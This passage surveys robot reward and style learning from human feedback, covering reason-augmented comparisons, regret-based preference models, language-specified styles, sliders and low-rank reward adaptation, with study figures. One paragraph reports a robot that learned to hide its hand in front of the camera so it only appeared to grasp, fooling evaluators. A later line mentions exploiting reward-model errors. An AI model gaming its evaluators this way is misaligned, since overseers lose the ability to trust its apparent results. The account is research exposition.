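People usually know something about why they chose a clip, but a plain comparison doesn't record their reasons. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people which features mattered and infer that the features people leave out did not matter. They also ask which value of each feature the person prefers, and train on both kinds of answer with equal weight.

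Suppose someone prefers a slow pull from the left end of the handle to a fast pull from the right, "because it was slower". The algorithm swaps the feature they didn't mention, the grip position, between the two pulls and adds a new comparison where a slow pull from the right beats a fast pull from the left. Each grip position is now preferred once and rejected once, so it can't explain the choices. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer can yield up to 31 extra comparisons.

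In simulations of choosing mushrooms by colour, smell and other features, this method needed fewer examples than plain comparisons to learn accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered. In a study of thirty-six people, twelve answered each type of question. Stating a preference on every feature took longer and felt harder than making plain comparisons. Adding a description of what mattered did not significantly increase time or difficulty, though with only twelve people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The experimenters gave participants the reward functions to apply, so the study did not test whether people can explain their own tastes.

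That study did not use robots, and it is harder to change one feature of a trajectory while keeping the others fixed than to do the same with a mushroom. For example, a pull's average speed cannot change if its distance and duration stay the same. Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant can also cause errors. A person who prefers a trajectory because "it was slower" may not mention that it also opened the drawer, because that goes without saying. If the algorithm then swaps success between the two trajectories, it creates a comparison in which a slow failure beats a fast success. A drawer-opening robot would need a rule that success always counts as mentioned.

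Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, drop the list of features. Their method, ReCouPLe, accepts a reason as a sentence, such as "it avoids collisions". A fixed language model turns the task description into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another list ψ. A trainable network turns the trajectory into a third list φ, and the reward is the inner product of trajectory and task:

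r = φ·θ

ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

The reward splits in the same way into r_reason = φ_reason·θ and r_rest = φ_rest·θ. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to r_reason alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice. One version of the method then adds a penalty for any difference in the remainder:

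(r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))²

For example, let ψ = (1, 0) represent gentleness, the second number represent the grip, and θ = (0.8, 0.6). The chosen pull has φ = (2, 1) and the rejected one φ = (0, −1). Their rewards are 2.2 and −0.6, a gap of 2.8, of which 1.6 comes from gentleness and 1.2 from the grip. A plain comparison would use the whole 2.8. ReCouPLe counts only the 1.6 and adds a penalty of 1.2² = 1.44 (times a chosen weight), which pushes the network to stop rewarding the grip. Another term keeps the reason, here gentleness, from determining the entire reward.

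A looser version, which only requires the reason to account for more of the gap than everything else does, suits trajectories that differ in several ways that matter. Under the strict version, if a person said "it was gentler" about a pair in which only the gentle pull succeeded, the network would wrongly learn to treat success as irrelevant. Asking for reasons therefore works best with pairs in which both trajectories succeed or both fail.

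Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated scenes with a large and a small cube, where the robot had to handle the large one. The reason was always a variant of "the cube is larger". In the picking task, the large cube was always red during training, and they swapped the colours for the test. With camera images and two training tasks, a plain reward model ranked only 17 percent of the picking pairs correctly after the swap, far worse than guessing, which shows that it had relied on colour. The strict version of ReCouPLe ranked 71 percent correctly, and 96 percent when trained on four tasks.

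The gains were smaller and less even when the input was object positions, sizes and colours instead of images. On picking, the strict version scored 82 percent, compared with 60 percent for a plain model trained on the same two tasks and 62 percent for an adaptation of pragmatic feature preferences. With four training tasks, it did slightly worse than the plain model on pulling (86 against 91 percent). Doubling the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task raised its picking score to 91 percent. Real users would skip reasons and phrase them differently, but the strict version still reached 78 percent when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, and varying the wording of the reasons improved the result slightly.

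A second set of tests used reasons closer to style, such as "maintains firm grip on puck" and "makes contact with puck sooner". After training on three tasks, the strict version correctly ranked 66 percent of pairs from a fourth task not used in training. The plain model ranked 55 percent correctly, only slightly better than guessing.

All the evidence so far comes from simulations in which a program supplied the reasons. In the puck tests, the program drew each reason at random, with higher probability for the parts of the true reward that most favoured the chosen attempt, so it could give a minor reason or sometimes name a quality on which the chosen attempt was no better. People's errors may be less random. People can be mistaken about themselves, like the drivers in the study by Basu and colleagues. Someone who says they preferred a pull because it was slow may have reacted to the noise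 instead.

### What judges see and how they answer

Even when people answer sincerely, they can only judge what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, an account of the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators approved, and the reward model learned to reward the appearance of grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

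This problem affects style more than success, because someone can usually check afterwards whether the drawer is open but can't tell from a video how hard the fingers squeezed. A robot that learns gentleness from silent clips could learn to approach the handle slowly but still crush it and let the drawer bang. Playing the sound and showing a force reading beside the video would serve the same purpose as the white lines.

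People may also judge clips by a different criterion from the one the algorithm assumes. The usual model takes R to be the sum of rewards within the clip, called the partial return. An alternative is regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions in the clip fell short of the best ones available. For example, two short clips might both start with the arm at rest, but in one it moves gently towards the drawer handle and in the other it stays still. If motion is penalised, staying still has the higher partial return, because both clips end before the drawer is open. But if the robot has only just enough time to open the drawer before a deadline, staying still makes it miss the deadline and so has the higher regret.

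Most people would probably pick the gentle approach. An algorithm that assumes partial return would then infer that they value movement itself. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to bring people's answers closer to the assumed model instead of changing the model. Participants compared a vehicle's paths through a grid world with known rewards for moves, coins and reaching a goal.

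Showing people each path's partial return or regret made their choices fit the corresponding model significantly better, but this requires knowing the true reward, which is what the algorithm is trying to learn. Teaching people to calculate either quantity also improved the fit, with ten people per group. When they moved to a new grid world with different rewards, the training in partial return still had an effect, but the training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Without any training, people's choices already fit the regret model better than the partial return model.

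The easiest change was to reword the question. Nine people per group answered one of three versions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers significantly towards partial return, while asking about decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly. The rewards learned from both reworded questions led to near-optimal behaviour more often. However, when people were trained in partial return, they followed that model more closely, but the reward learned from their answers in the same grid world was worse than the control group's.

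For a task as short as opening a drawer, showing complete attempts is a simpler way to avoid the mismatch. If two attempts start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance events, the regret of each is the best achievable total reward minus the total it earned. The best achievable total is the same for both, so partial return and regret rank them identically.

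## Stating a style directly, in words or with a slider

In the study by Palan and colleagues, people waited more than 11 minutes in total for the robot to generate 15 comparisons. Saying "open it more gently" takes two seconds, but the robot then has to translate the words into newtons or metres per second.

### Why "gently" is hard to follow

A word like "forcefully" doesn't specify a fixed amount of force, since the right amount depends on the object. Style also varies continuously, while labels divide it into a few coarse steps. Robledo and colleagues note that several trajectories could be labeled "closing the door forcefully" even if some use more force than others. For a wiping task, they had a language model write labels for five heights of the robot's arm (the lower the arm, the harder it presses). The labels for two of the five heights include the phrase "moderate contact".

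Most robot data has no style labels. A recording usually comes with an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", whether the robot cleaned quickly or slowly. A policy that learns only from such recordings has no examples that connect "gently" to a way of moving. Wu and colleagues' policy did respond to "gently", but its training instructions contained the word. Precise labels are difficult to add by hand. In *PECAN*, Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey point out that someone who shows a car how to brake smoothly can't easily put a number on how smooth the braking was.

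### Letting a language model write the reward

In 2023, *Language to Rewards* and *Text2Reward* used large language models to turn instructions into reward code. In *Language to Rewards*, the model filled in the targets and weights of ready-made reward terms, and an optimiser found a motion that scored well. In *Text2Reward*, the model wrote the reward function as a program. People could then watch the trained robot and say what was wrong, and the model revised the program.

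An engineer can read such code. If the model has translated "gently" into a penalty on squared speed with λ = 5, the engineer can change the penalty or its weight. But the model has to choose both before anyone sees their effect. If it penalises speed instead of squared speed, for example, no weight will slow the drawer by much.

Even with the right penalty, "a bit gentler" doesn't correspond to any fixed change in λ. Suppose the model doubles λ in response. With the discounted drawer reward from earlier, raising λ from 1 to 2 lengthens the best pull from 1.9 to 2.7 seconds. Raising it from 20 to 40 lengthens the best pull from about 10 to 17.5 seconds, and raising it from 40 to 80 leaves the drawer shut.

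In *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader et al., 2026), the language model has a smaller role and only proposes changes to the weights of features that a designer has already chosen.

### Turning a phrase into a comparison

A phrase such as "move slower" can also stand in for one trajectory in a comparison. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the user watches one trajectory and says how it should change. The robot treats "move slower" as a preference for an imaginary, slower trajectory over the one it showed.

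To imagine that trajectory, the robot needs to know what phrases do to motions. One network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers φ, and another turns a phrase into a list ψ of the same length. They train on pairs of trajectories, A and B, with a phrase that describes how B differs from A:

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))))

This is the comparison loss from the previous section, with ψ·(φ_B − φ_A) in place of the gap between two rewards. It is small when ψ points in the same direction as the change from A to B. At this stage the phrases only describe how B differs from A, so "faster" is correct for a faster trajectory even if nobody wants speed.

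After this training, φ + ψ represents the trajectory the user saw, changed in the way the user asked. The reward model then learns to score φ + ψ higher than φ, and also higher than φ + ψ′, where ψ′ is some other phrase the user could have chosen. The second comparison assumes that people ask for the change they want most, so someone who says "slower" cares more about speed than about the height of the arm. This is plausible, but people may also ask for whatever is easiest to put into words.

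If the reward were a weighted sum of the numbers in φ, slowing down by a given amount would raise it equally however slow the robot already was, so the robot could learn that slower is better but not what speed is slow enough. Hirota and colleagues instead use a neural network for the reward, which can in principle learn a peak between a speed at which the user said "slower" and one at which they said "faster".

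They also tried a robot that learned no reward and instead picked, from a fixed set, the trajectory that best matched the latest request. In simulation its behaviour improved but never reached the best trajectory, because a robot that keeps no record of earlier requests can cycle between fairly good options.

Ten people then taught a real arm to pick up a spoon while avoiding a pan, once with typed phrases and once with comparisons, for 20 rounds each. In a survey afterwards, the language method scored 23.9 percent higher on average. The survey covered several aspects of the method, so this figure does not measure how much better the robot moved. People also rated the trajectories the robot ranked highest, and these ratings were significantly higher with language over the whole session.

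Each round took 11.3 percent less time with language than with comparisons, even though people had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten participants found language time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. However, eight found comparisons convenient and six found language convenient. The same ten people had just used a language-based method in an earlier study, which may have improved the results for language here.

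The method needed a lot of preparation. Hirota and colleagues collected 321 trajectories and 496 phrases for this one kitchen scene, and generated the pairings from three hand-designed features: speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. Each phrase describes a change in one feature. The method isn't designed for vaguer requests such as "Be careful around that stove", which are closer to how people talk.

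### Attributes that users can turn up or down

If designers know which qualities users will want to adjust, they can build a control for each. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) does this for qualities such as the softness of a walking robot's steps. Its main method learns to score softness from clips that a developer has ranked from least to most soft. It then trains a reward function that takes a target score and gives higher rewards to trajectories whose softness is closer to the target.

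Unlike a penalty on speed, a target doesn't favour ever slower movement. A target softness of 0.7 makes 0.9 as bad as 0.5.

The user doesn't have to know the number. Suppose softness runs from 0 to 1 and the user would be happy with anything close to 0.7. The robot first shows 0.5, and the user asks for more. It shows 0.75, and the user asks for less. It shows 0.625, and the user asks for more. It then shows 0.69, which is close enough. Each answer halves the remaining range, so three or four answers are enough to choose among ten levels.

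Guan and colleagues tested this on 20 target behaviours in each of four simulated tasks. The table compares it with learning from comparisons. The averages count only attempts that reached the target.

| Task | Targets reached with attributes | Average number of answers | Targets reached with comparisons | Average number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 84.6 |
| Lifting with an arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 159.5 |
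| Changing lanes | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162.3 |
| Moving like a snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | not reported |

The difference is large, but it leaves out the developer's work. Learning two attributes took about 200 labelled clips, although later users can share the result. There was no user study, and a program supplied all the feedback. It measured softness by how fast the robot moved and how fast its feet landed, which might not be what a person means by "softer".

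The method did worse near the extremes, such as very soft movement. In one failed attempt, raising the target for step size didn't lengthen the robot's steps, so the search got stuck. Guan and colleagues traced such failures mainly to the reward function, because the softness scores were accurate even at the extremes.

A second version of the method changes the current behaviour by the smallest noticeable amount each time the user asks. It can handle an open-ended list of attributes, but it reached fewer targets than the first version and usually needed more answers. The developer also has to find pairs of clips that differ slightly in one attribute and nothing else.

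### Picking a style from a learned space

PECAN, the method of Nemlekar and colleagues, lets the user choose a style with a slider or by clicking on a square. It does not learn a reward function. Two networks compress each demonstration, one into a code for the task and the other into a code for the style, and a third network reconstructs the trajectory from the two codes. When the user picks a style, the third network can produce a trajectory in that style for every task it has learned.

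Without labels, the networks might put "stay far from the person" at one end of the slider for handing over a plate and at the other end for pouring coffee. To prevent this, people only have to label the most extreme demonstrations in each task, and training pushes those with the same label to the same end.

In the first of three user studies, 14 people used a slider to set how far a real robot arm stayed from them while it handed over a plate, placed a cup and poured coffee. They could preview the motion for the first two tasks but not for pouring coffee. With PECAN, they needed significantly fewer attempts at the coffee task than with an earlier method whose slider was less consistent across tasks, and 11 of the 14 preferred PECAN. The networks had learned from only eight demonstrations per participant.

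The other two studies tested PECAN against comparisons for setting a simulated car's speed and its distance from other cars. Ten people without practice needed an average of 6.1 clicks with PECAN and 7.2 comparisons, but the difference was not significant. Ten others, who first practised each method for ten minutes, needed 2.1 clicks and 3.9 comparisons per style, a significant difference, and nine of them preferred PECAN. One complained that the comparisons often raised or lowered speed and distance together when the target required raising one and lowering the other.

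PECAN's users also complained that the axes had no labels and that equal movements across the square didn't produce equal changes in driving. After a few clicks, they could tell which direction to move but not how far.

### Making equal steps mean equal changes

*TacStyle*, which Nemlekar also worked on, addresses both complaints. Robledo and colleagues space the styles evenly along the slider and let a language model move it, so the user only has to say which style they want.

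During training, an encoder network takes a whole demonstration and compresses it into one number, z. The policy receives z along with what the robot senses, and learns to imitate the demonstrated actions. Two demonstrations may contain different actions in the same situation, for example if one person wiped firmly and another lightly. The policy can imitate both only if z distinguishes them, so the encoder learns to put the style into z.

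A second loss spaces the values of z. For every pair of demonstrations i and j, it adds

(|z_i − z_j| − β·d_ij)²

Here d_ij is the average distance between the two demonstrations' states at matching moments, and β is a scale factor. Suppose the firmest wipe has z = 0, the lightest has z = 1 and the distance between them is 10. A third wipe is 2.5 from the firmest and 7.5 from the lightest. With β = 0.1, the loss is zero only if the third wipe has z = 0.25. If the encoder puts it at 0.6 instead, its pairings with the firmest and lightest wipes each add 0.35², or about 0.12, to the loss.

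Training also adjusts β, so it could reduce this loss to zero by setting β to zero and making the encoder give every demonstration the same z. The imitation loss discourages this, because the policy would then lack information about how firmly to wipe. A more serious weakness is that d includes every difference between two demonstrations, even those unrelated to the intended style. Two equally gentle pulls from opposite ends of a drawer handle would therefore have different values of z.

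When the robot is in use, a language model replaces the encoder. It receives the range of z, the current value, a label for each end (such as "firm" and "soft") and the user's request, and it returns a new z. Robledo and colleagues argue that an orderly scale lets the model interpolate without further explanation. But they also tell the model in the prompt that styles vary linearly. They define "slightly more" as a step of about 10 to 20 percent of the range and "much more" as 30 to 40 percent, so they have decided in advance much of what the user's words mean.

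They tested TacStyle on two tasks. A simulated arm wiped a table after 30 demonstrations at five heights, and a real arm folded a T-shirt with a human partner after 15 demonstrations at three levels of tightness. The targets included styles between the demonstrated ones. For comparison, they trained policies that received the style as words instead of a number. TacStyle, with labels for only the two extreme styles, had the lowest average error on both tasks. The word-based policies came close when they had labels for every style in the data, but did worst with labels for only the extremes.

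The spacing loss clearly helped only in folding. In wiping, the method did about as well without it, perhaps because only a few joints determined the style. The error measure covered the arm's position, not the force on the table or the cloth. Height largely determines pressure in the wiping simulation, but on a real table a small error in height could change the force a lot.

In another folding test, the robot started with the tightest fold and received the request "fold a bit more loosely than before" five times. Starting from the loosest fold, it received the opposite request three times. TacStyle moved step by step in the right direction each time. The word-based policy soon settled on a fixed tightness, which was similar for both requests.

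This policy had no record of the previous fold, so it could hardly have followed a request that said "than before". But a version that also received a description of the previous fold did no better. This may be partly because the network that encoded the requests gave "more tightly" and "more loosely" similar codes. A policy that receives nearly the same input for opposite requests will tend to do nearly the same thing.

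The language model GPT-4o mini wrote all the requests, and a second copy of it interpreted them. Their interpretations of "moderately firm" probably match more often than two people's would. Because z is a single number, the method can't yet handle requests for two things at once, such as "wipe firmly but slowly".

### Speed and quality labels in a general robot model

TacStyle trains a separate policy for each task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a single vision-language-action model for many household tasks and puts information about style into the model's instructions. Physical Intelligence, the company that made the model, began offering its latest models to outside developers in a beta programme in October 2026.

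During training, most recordings come with labels for how long the whole attempt took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake at a given point. The duration comes from the recording itself, and people supply the other two labels. The model can learn from clumsy attempts without becoming clumsy because the labels teach it what attempts of different quality look like. Torne and colleagues' policy works similarly, taking scores on axes named by annotators.

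The labels help. Ai and colleagues trained versions of the model on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of their laundry-folding data, and on all of it. With labels, performance kept improving as they added worse data, while without labels it could decline. The model with labels also did better than one without at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes, especially in successes per hour.

These results don't show that the model can make the robot move gently on request. In their tests, Ai and colleagues always asked for quality 5, no mistakes, and a duration shorter than that of about 85 percent of the recordings of the task. They also used a technique that exaggerates the effect of the labels, which pushed the robot further towards fast, high-quality work. They report no test in which they asked for slower or softer motion and measured whether the robot produced it.

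The speed label is also too coarse for opening a drawer. It groups durations into intervals of 500 time steps, or 10 seconds on most of the robots, so a 0.6-second yank and a slow three-second pull could easily get the same label. The quality score reflects the annotators' standards, not those of a particular user.

The model can also take a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues give the example of the instruction "open the fridge door", which doesn't specify how to grasp the handle. A picture can specify the grasp, but not how hard to squeeze.

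### What people can and can't name

Stating a style directly was faster than making comparisons in the studies above, at least after some practice. But the experimenters in the PECAN studies assigned the target styles, so people driving the simulated car knew which speed and distance they were aiming for. They succeeded if they came within 15 kilometres per hour and 5 feet of those targets. Users at home would first have to work out which aspect of the robot's behaviour bothers them, such as its speed.

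The parent of the sleeping child may say "slower" when the problem is the bang at the end. No position on a speed slider produces a fast pull that brakes over the last five centimetres. If the robot instead showed the parent two pulls with sound, one of which braked at the end, the parent could choose the quiet one without knowing why it was quiet. The reward model would still need an input that distinguishes the two pulls.

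On the other hand, mistakes are easier to correct with a slider than with comparisons. The drivers in the study by Basu and colleagues often misjudged their own style. A driver like them might set the car to drive too aggressively, but would probably notice on the first ride and move the slider back. When a robot infers a reward from choices, users may see that something is wrong without knowing which answer caused it. One participant in the PECAN studies couldn't understand why the car's behaviour didn't change as intended after a comparison.

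Some people also prefer to choose between trajectories they have watched. One of PECAN's users liked being able to "just observe and then decide", even though it took longer. A home robot could offer both methods, starting with a slider for speed or force. If the user keeps moving the slider back and forth, it probably controls the wrong quality, and the robot could then show pairs of trajectories that differ in other ways.

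## Adding a style to a robot that already does the task

Most users will get a robot that someone else has already trained. In a simulated drawer-closing task, Marta and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train the original reward model. Answering them would take a person about 14 hours at ten seconds each. A new user who wants the robot to close the drawer in a particular way might answer 200 in about half an hour. Those answers have to change how the robot moves without undoing what it learned from the original 5,000.

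### How style data can erase the task

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the whole reward model on the new comparisons. Marta and colleagues did this for a simulated user who wanted the robot to close the drawer from the right. After 200 comparisons, the reward model gave high scores to only a narrow range of states. A robot trained with this model learned to avoid the left side, but it no longer closed the drawer reliably and might push the table from the right instead. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

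This happens partly because comparing two successes has the same weakness here as it did with the slow and fast pulls earlier. If both clips end with a closed drawer, training can keep raising the penalty for being on the left until the robot earns the most reward by leaving the drawer alone.

A neural network can also stop giving the closed drawer a high score. Such comparisons don't change the task's weight in the two-weight drawer formula, but a network uses the same weights to score every state. Lowering the scores of states on the left therefore also changes the scores of other states, including ones the new comparisons don't cover.

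### A small correction to a frozen reward

FLoRA, the remedy that Marta and colleagues propose, uses low-rank adaptation, a technique developed for large language models. Each layer of the reward network multiplies a list of inputs x by a matrix of weights ψ0. FLoRA keeps ψ0 fixed and adds a correction made of two smaller matrices:

output = ψ0·x + (α/r)·ψB·ψA·x

The matrix ψA condenses the inputs into r numbers, and ψB spreads those r numbers across the layer's outputs. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be, and α sets its strength. The method has four steps:

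1. Freeze the original weights.
2. Set ψA to small random numbers and ψB to zero, so that the adapted reward starts out identical to the original.
3. Train only ψA and ψB on the new comparisons, with the usual loss.
4. Train a policy to maximise the adapted reward.

A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 256 × 256 = 65,536 frozen weights. With r = 16, the value used in the experiments, ψA and ψB have 16 × 256 = 4,096 weights each. Training on the user's comparisons therefore adjusts 8,192 weights in that layer, an eighth as many as full fine-tuning would.

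The last two steps alternate. When the style was closing the drawer slowly, the robot received ten comparisons every 10,000 training steps until it had 200, so a real user would have to give feedback on 20 separate occasions. FLoRA tries to preserve the objective, but the policies in these experiments started from scratch, so the robot had to relearn the skill. The method can also start from an existing policy.

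The reward can still change when the original weights are frozen, because the robot's score also depends on the correction. Marta and colleagues measured how far each method moved the drawer-closing reward from the original, using a distance that ignores changes that can't affect the best policy, such as potential-based shaping. Fine-tuning moved it by 0.327 and FLoRA by 0.216, about two-thirds as far. Freezing does guarantee that the user can recover the original reward exactly by deleting ψA and ψB.

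Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, freeze the whole original reward function and add a learned offset to its output. In a simulated button-pressing task, fine-tuning a reward learned from demonstrations stalled at 20 percent success, while adding an offset to the same reward reached 100 percent. Adding an offset also reached 100 percent when they deliberately reversed the sign of a hand-written original reward, because the offset learned to undo the reversal. This is useful if the original reward is wrong, but it also means that a large enough offset can cancel a correct reward, even a frozen one. The experiments tested how well robots learned tasks and did not test style.

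### What FLoRA kept and what it lost

The next table gives the results for drawer closing. The style score is the arm's distance left of centre, summed over the attempt and made negative, so 0 is best. SURF generates extra training comparisons automatically, and co-training mixes the original comparisons with the new ones.

| Method | Task reward, 200 comparisons | Style score, 200 comparisons | Task reward, 400 comparisons | Style score, 400 comparisons |
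|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 3,576 | −94 | 4,622 | −3.9 |
| SURF | 3,506 | −126 | 4,203 | −1.0 |
| Co-training | 2,432 | −29 | 3,663 | −3.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 2,971 | −18 | 3,412 | −10.7 |

With 200 comparisons, FLoRA kept more of the task reward than fine-tuning but did worse on style. Neither difference is easy to interpret. The 605-point gap in task reward is smaller than the reported spread over five training runs, which is about ±900 for each method. An arm that waits on the right without touching the drawer gets a perfect style score, so fine-tuning's better style score (−18) could mean that the robot approached from the right more often or that it reached for the drawer less often.

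The evidence is stronger with 400 comparisons, where FLoRA beat fine-tuning on both measures and its task reward varied by ±59, compared with ±991 for fine-tuning. Across six simulated tasks, each with two amounts of data, FLoRA had a higher task reward than fine-tuning in all 12 cases and a better style score in 8. Fine-tuning did the most damage in a button-pressing task, where its task reward after 200 comparisons was 210, against 1,044 for FLoRA.

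SURF came closer to matching FLoRA, with a higher task reward in 3 of the 12 cases and a tie in another. The two methods can also be combined, and on drawer closing the combination beat each method alone on both task and style.

In the simulated tasks, a program answered all the comparisons by picking the clip with the higher sum of task and style reward, with errors about 10 percent of the time. The new comparisons therefore contained information about the task, which should have made forgetting less likely than with answers about style alone. Marta and colleagues also use this sum to judge the methods, and report that FLoRA's was 19 percent higher on average in drawer closing. But the task reward runs into the thousands and the style scores are mostly in the tens, so the sum barely reflects style.

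FLoRA still trades off task against style. In a test with a simulated running robot, a larger α during training produced more of the style and less of the original task reward. Someone still has to choose α, as with λ. The rank mattered much less, and values from 2 to 32 gave similar results.

Marta and colleagues then trained policies in simulation to close a drawer slowly and ran them on a real arm:

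| Method | Distance pushed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| FLoRA | 2.58 cm | 1.8 cm/s |
| SURF | 1.40 cm | 2.9 cm/s |
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 cm | 2.3 cm/s |

In six attempts per method, FLoRA pushed the drawer furthest and moved slowest, but no method closed it because the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one. Speeds were averaged over the whole attempt, so an arm that stalled against the spring would have a low average speed however it was trained. A program answered the preference comparisons here too, although Marta and colleagues saw no difference when they answered the comparisons themselves.

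A four-legged robot that had to follow a person while staying on one side provides better evidence. After 100 comparisons, each method had 20 attempts. The robot reached its position in 65 percent of attempts with FLoRA, 75 percent with SURF and 10 percent with fine-tuning. But its built-in collision avoidance had to intervene 40 percent of the time with SURF, compared with 10 percent with FLoRA.

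### Forgetting less or learning less

A small correction might protect the robot's performance on the task simply because it learns less from the new data. If so, a user could get the same protection by stopping ordinary fine-tuning early.

Research on language models gives some support to this suspicion. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model learned several language tasks one after another. Low-rank adaptation reduced forgetting of earlier tasks from 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning to 0.6 percent, but it also lowered final accuracy across the tasks from 64.5 to 59.5 percent. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that the two methods forgot similar amounts when they had learned about the same amount. On one set of medical questions, low-rank adaptation forgot 50.4 percent and full fine-tuning 46.5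 percent. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier findings that low-rank adaptation often forgets less, though not always.

FLoRA's results with 200 drawer comparisons fit this explanation, since it kept more of the task and learned less of the style. With 400 comparisons, however, FLoRA did better on both, which does not fit. Marta and colleagues tested three alternatives to FLoRA but did not include fine-tuning that stopped early, which would have been a useful comparison.

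Large pretrained models may also be less prone to forgetting than FLoRA's reward network, which has only three hidden layers of 256 units. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained vision-language-action models on one task after another and found little or no forgetting. They combined a large pretrained model, low-rank adaptation, and reinforcement learning from the robot's own current attempts, and removing any one of these increased forgetting significantly. But they adapted policies to new tasks, so it is uncertain whether a reward model would be as robust when it learns a style.

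### A correction to the robot's actions

An engineer can also freeze the policy and learn a correction to its actions. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) did this in *How to Peel with a Knife* with a robot arm that peels fruit and vegetables. The arm has a force sensor and two cameras near the knife. It first learned to peel by imitating strokes a person performed by remote control (50 for cucumbers, 150 for apples and 200 for potatoes).

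One expert then gave each recorded stroke an overall score from 0 to 9, where 3 meant "too short" and 9 meant "long, thin", and labelled the thickness of the peel at half-second intervals. A weighted sum combined the two ratings, with thickness counting for 85 percent on apples and 75 percent on potatoes. The overall score didn't count wherever the peel was far too thick, so a good stroke earned no credit for those moments. A reward model trained to predict the combined rating ranked more than 90 percent of pairs correctly on recordings it had not seen.

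A second, small network outputs a correction that the robot adds to the frozen policy's action:

final action = base action + correction

To train it, Lin and colleagues minimise

w × (correction − (recorded action − base action))² + λ × correction²

averaged over the recordings. The weight w is proportional to exp(β × reward), so the network mainly imitates the best-rated moments. The second term keeps corrections small, and λ here has nothing to do with the weight on style in earlier sections.

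Suppose the base policy cuts 2 millimetres deep. In similar situations, one recording shows a cut 1 millimetre deep with a reward of 1, and another shows a cut 3 millimetres deep with a reward of 0.3. With β = 3, the better recording counts about eight times as much as the other. Ignoring the λ term, the network learns a correction of about −0.8 millimetres, so the final depth is about 1.2 millimetres. It can't learn to cut 0.5 millimetres deep, because no recording shows that. But the robot never searches for actions that maximise the reward model's score, so it has less opportunity to exploit the model's errors than the robots Tien and colleagues trained.

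| Method | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Frozen policy with correction | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Correction trained on overall scores only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Direct fine-tuning of the base policy | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |

Lin and colleagues report 100 percent success on cucumbers, apples and potatoes, and improvements of "up to 40%" from the correction. The 40 percent figure comes from apples, where success rose from three attempts in five to five in five. With so few attempts, the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (23 to 88 percent and 57 to 100 percent). The advantage over direct fine-tuning is clearer, at least on apples, where direct fine-tuning failed all five attempts and the intervals do not overlap.

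In the third row, the original policy was frozen, but a bad correction on top of it still reduced success on apples from 60 percent to zero. Several other ways of defining or using the reward also led to complete failure on apples. As with FLoRA, freezing the original policy makes it recoverable but doesn't guarantee that the adapted robot still works.

"Success" in this study means a score above 3 on the expert's scale, so the same rubric defined both the training signal and the test. Much of the rubric concerns the peel, which is arguably a result rather than a way of moving. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed at one fixed standard of quality and did not model differences between users. A cook who wants thick peels to remove blemishes would need new ratings.

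### Choosing what to freeze

Freezing the reward suits changes that require a very different movement. If a robot has always closed the drawer from the left, a new policy trained on the adapted reward can learn to approach from the right, whereas a small correction to each action is unlikely to move the arm to the other side. But learning a new movement takes a lot of practice. The slow-closing policies trained for a million steps, which would take about 28 hours on a real arm at ten steps per second. The training therefore took place in simulation, which is why the mismatch in the spring mattered.

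Freezing the policy suits a change that stays close to what the robot already does. For the parent of the sleeping child, the robot could pull the drawer as usual but brake over the last five centimetres. Lin and colleagues' method would need no new practice if some of the recorded pulls already braked at the end. The method would also preserve how the robot grips the handle and manages contact, which are hard to relearn from a few hundred examples. However, the frozen policy contains no separate statement of the goal, so the method doesn't check that the drawer still opens.

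The form of the correction also matters. Suppose a policy chooses at random between pulling at 0.2 and at 1.2 metres per second. Subtracting 0.1 from both gives 0.1 and 1.1, and no fixed subtraction makes both pulls gentle. Lin and colleagues' correction can treat the two pulls differently because it receives the base action as an input. In *Warp*, Hirschowitz and Ramos (2026) compared corrections that only shift a policy's actions with ones that also rescale or reshape their spread. After changes such as a heavier object, shifting recovered 21 percent of the lost performance, shifting and rescaling recovered 34 percent, and their reshaping method recovered 88 percent. With a different training algorithm, the best method varied by task.

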